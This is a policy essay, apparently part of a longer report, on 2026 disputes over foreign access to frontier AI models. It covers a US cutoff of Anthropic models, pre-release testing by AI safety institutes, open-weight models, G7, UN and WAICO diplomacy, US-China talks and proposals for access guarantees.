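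Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release but did not get pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 in September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model although it had given similar American organisations access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called this "just the start of what is to come" and said that a British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious" (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). He thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

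His prediction may be right, but one model is not much evidence for it. No government order is known to have required Anthropic's decision, and the company may have had reasons unrelated to export controls. OpenAI gave the EU's cybersecurity agency its newest model in the same month.

If foreign institutes lose access, other governments will have to rely on American tests of American models. They were in a similar position in June, when Commerce cited an evaluation that it has never published. A second opinion from a foreign institute might have helped settle whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious. But every outside team with access is another possible source of leaks. RUSI (2026), a report on secure access for third-party evaluators, treats such access as both a way to improve assessments and a source of security risks.

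Evaluators can test open weights without anyone's permission, so any foreign institute with enough chips could test GLM-5.2 as CAISI did. Outsiders can therefore examine the best published Chinese models more freely than the best American ones.

### Trust in offers to share AI

The US government wants other countries to build on American AI, but cutting off foreign users makes doing so less attractive. Newsday (2026) reported that the dispute with Anthropic had increased European distrust of American dominance in technology just before the G7 summit. Company founders and government advisers predicted that the effects would last after the controls ended (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic lifts export curbs as AI sovereignty fears grow*).

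Governments' next actions do not fit this account very well. On 25 and 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, its supply-chain group. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten new partners joined, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement on opportunities from AI.

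The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, so these governments risked little by joining, and they needed secure supplies of chips whatever they thought of the June order. Distrust might show later in which models they buy for their hospitals and ministries. So far there is good evidence that the order made allies complain, but little that it made them refuse American offers.

### How a cutoff could weaken the next one

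People who lose access to a closed model have a reason to switch to one they can download. If enough of them switch, the next cutoff will affect fewer people. Some steps in this argument have better evidence than others.

1. **A cutoff makes closed models look less dependable.** The June order did this, judging by the reactions in Europe and Seoul.

2. **Users move to open weights.** Many people said they would, but the data from that summer cannot separate fear of a cutoff from the appeal of better Chinese models.

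3. **Developers publish more open models to meet the demand.** This is plausible but hard to show. Webster lists other reasons for Chinese companies to publish: it attracts investors and staff, and it spares them from serving every user with scarce chips. However, Alibaba and Moonshot now seek a share of the revenue that outside hosts earn from their largest models. Under such terms, more demand for hosted open weights means more money for the developer, which makes it more likely to publish the next version.

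4. **The next control reaches fewer people.** Suppose that each cutoff leads 10% of the remaining foreign users to switch to open weights for good. After three cutoffs, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of them would still depend on closed models. The people a government most wants to stop may leave first, because someone planning an attack has the most reason to avoid an account that the provider monitors.

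Nobody has shown that this whole sequence happened in 2026. Both American restrictions ended within three weeks, before most companies could have rebuilt their software around another model. A six-month cutoff would be a much better test.

The argument also assumes that developers will keep releasing strong open-weight models, most of which come from China. MOFCOM's draft export rules would reduce that supply only if officials started to delay or refuse the automatic licences.

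Webster considers what might lead Chinese officials to ban the publication of models. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the government already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model seems more likely to persuade them, since it could damage the country's reputation as the Covid pandemic did. Proof that a model had helped someone design a pathogen might also persuade them. Even then, officials could require safer training instead of banning publication.

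If China stopped open releases, people who had left American services for Chinese open models would have only ageing copies. Some would probably return to closed American models, where American cutoffs would affect them again. A Chinese restriction on weights could therefore make American restrictions on use more effective and leave users in third countries worse off.

### What the G7 and the United Nations did

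The main texts that came out of this year's forums differ in legal force, but none of them guarantees access.

| Forum | Main text or outcome | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Evian, 15–17 June | Leaders' statement | Political commitment |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July | Co-chairs' summary | None |
| UN scientific panel, July | Preliminary report | None; it makes no recommendations |
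| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai, 16 July | Founding agreement | A treaty, binding on its members once in force |
| US–China summits, May to November | Separate statements by the two governments | Political commitment |

The G7 met three days after the June order. For the first time, the heads of several AI companies joined a working session with the leaders to discuss access to frontier models, according to the G7 Research Group. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that it was in the "mutual interest" of Europe and the United States for their citizens and companies to use the best models safely (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). The French government worried that allies without these models could not protect their power, water and health networks. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the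 "trusted partners" scheme as a compromise between this pressure and the US government's wish not to open its models to everyone.

techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed the scheme, but it does not appear in the economic statement that they issued. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information. They also called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions". That would have been a striking thing to say five days after the June letter, except that the paragraph is about energy and other commodities.

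The UN meeting in Geneva was open to all 193 member states, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN set it up to discuss cooperation and share good practice, not to negotiate rules (United Nations, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries, Tanner and colleagues report. The American delegate, a White House science adviser, talked mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

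In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs also wrote in their summary that countries need not only access to AI but the ability to develop and govern it themselves. Given the events of June, this priority makes sense for governments, because a foreign state cannot cut off the expertise of engineers they have trained.

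The UN's 40-member scientific panel told the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its work. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Both the panel and the delegates worried that regions were governing AI in increasingly different ways, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

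The separate series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 met in India in February, before the June order. The declarations from earlier summits were voluntary, so users who lost access could not rely on them either.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's organisation, WAICO, is the only new body of 2026 based on a treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, so it was not a reaction to the American order. But the order came at a convenient time for China. Five days later, on 17 June, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call for help in closing the digital divide.

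Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 16 July (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). A country that signs a treaty like this is usually not fully bound until it and enough others have ratified it.

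A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) promised members easier technology exports, but a ministry can change such a policy without amending any treaty.

The promise also has limited value, because membership would help mainly where an exporter needs an ordinary licence, such as when a developer installs a restricted, unpublished model on a customer's own servers. A ministry in Brazil might then get its model sooner than a ministry in Germany, but most users in either country would notice no difference.

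If MOFCOM later stopped granting automatic licences for open weights, the promise would become much more valuable. Members might then be able to get models that other countries could not, which would give China a strong way to attract new members and a way to keep existing ones compliant.

### Talks between the United States and China

China and the United States started with different levels of commitment to the AI dialogue. China announced it as a formal outcome of the May summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted in Asia Times that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and that the United States would not compromise on export controls.

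In September the US and Chinese leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). ABC News found few details in the Chinese statement and no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

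Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the leaders met in Shenzhen, he reported one substantive agreement, that humans should always be involved in major military actions. That agreement does not cover civilian access to models. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

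Chen was therefore largely right about export controls. Whether "toothless" is fair is harder to judge, because a reliable incident channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding even if it is not binding. The November talks also show that the two governments can keep talking while they tighten controls, at least when those controls are on chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

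### Proposals for rules on access

**Guaranteed access for allies.** Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This makes sense because a company cannot promise to disobey its own government. But the company must also be able to apply the guarantee as soon as an order arrives. In June Anthropic could not identify which of its users were American, and it could not have identified Britons or Canadians either. A useful guarantee would therefore name organisations in advance. Lutnick used a list of named organisations when he partly restored access to Mythos 5.

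Such a list would benefit the organisations on it, but it could widen the gap between allies and everyone else. Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries, few of which have chips or machines that would give Washington a reason to include them.

**Notice before a cutoff.** A promise of notice would be easier to get than a promise of access, because it would leave each government free to act. The US–China incident channel could carry such warnings, though what the two governments have announced concerns incidents, not restrictions. Notice does have a cost. If the 24,000 or so false accounts in Anthropic's distillation report had each sent 100 requests a day during a week's public notice, they would have collected:

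24,000 accounts × 100 requests × 7 days = 16.8 million exchanges

Advance notice of a ban would be even worse for open weights, because everyone could download the files before it began. A confidential warning to allied governments would avoid most of this problem and still let them prepare their hospitals and power companies.

**Joint evaluation.** Governments can share testing methods without sharing models. Bessent suggested only this kind of sharing for the United States and China. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing capacity. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a July meeting broadly agreed that the world needs independent evaluators as well as the government institutes.

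Chinese and American teams are unlikely to gain internal access to each other's closed models soon. They could start by testing open models, which both can download, and comparing results. CAISI and AISI have already published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. If Chinese testers ran the same tests, the Chinese and American governments would learn whether they at least agree about what a model can do.

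In November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Those talks could naturally include an agreed test for publishing weights. The test would cover most frontier models, because the two countries make almost all of them. A test of dangerous abilities would suit this purpose better than a computing threshold, but both sides would have to use a benchmark that neither keeps secret.

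Third countries have reason to be wary of such a deal because two governments could end the supply of strong open weights for everyone, and the countries that depend on those weights would have no say. These countries would be safer if the agreement covered only specific abilities, such as help with pathogens, and let developers publish a model after removing those abilities.

Of the four ideas, joint tests of open models and confidential notice between allies seem the most achievable, because neither requires a government to give up its newfound power to control access.

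### Control of weights or protection against concentrated power

People who want tighter control of weights worry most about irreversible mistakes. A government can lift a ban on publication after a year, but it cannot undo a release. Anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards. Bessent's protocol against non-state actors follows from this view, as do the stricter proposals that Chinese scholars made in May.

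Supporters of open weights fear that a few companies and two governments will decide who may use frontier AI. In Geneva, civil society groups repeated their long-standing concern about the power of a few large technology companies. Part of the US government seems to share this concern. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition, which would explain why the administration left open models out of its framework.

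The June order is the most direct support yet for the second group's fears, since users in every country lost access to a product because of one letter. But open weights protect people less than their supporters sometimes suggest. A country with hardly any chips gains little from a free model that needs eight of the best ones to run, and the UN panel's figures show how many countries are in that position. Most of the strongest open models also come from companies that a single government can stop from publishing the next version.

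Webster points out that the danger of a published model depends on who uses it and with what resources. Using Mythos to find serious flaws took a team of experts and a great deal of computing power. The American and British institutes judged recent Chinese models to be well behind the best American ones at carrying out attacks, although Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. On that evidence, the benefits of publishing models like K3 seem to outweigh the risks for now.

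The case for publishing model weights gets weaker as models become more capable, but there are alternatives to a ban. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, weaken particular skills before release, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, or offer a model through an API for some weeks while outsiders test it. This delay does users little harm if the weights are then released. But if a government can extend it indefinitely, users again depend on a service that someone else can switch off.
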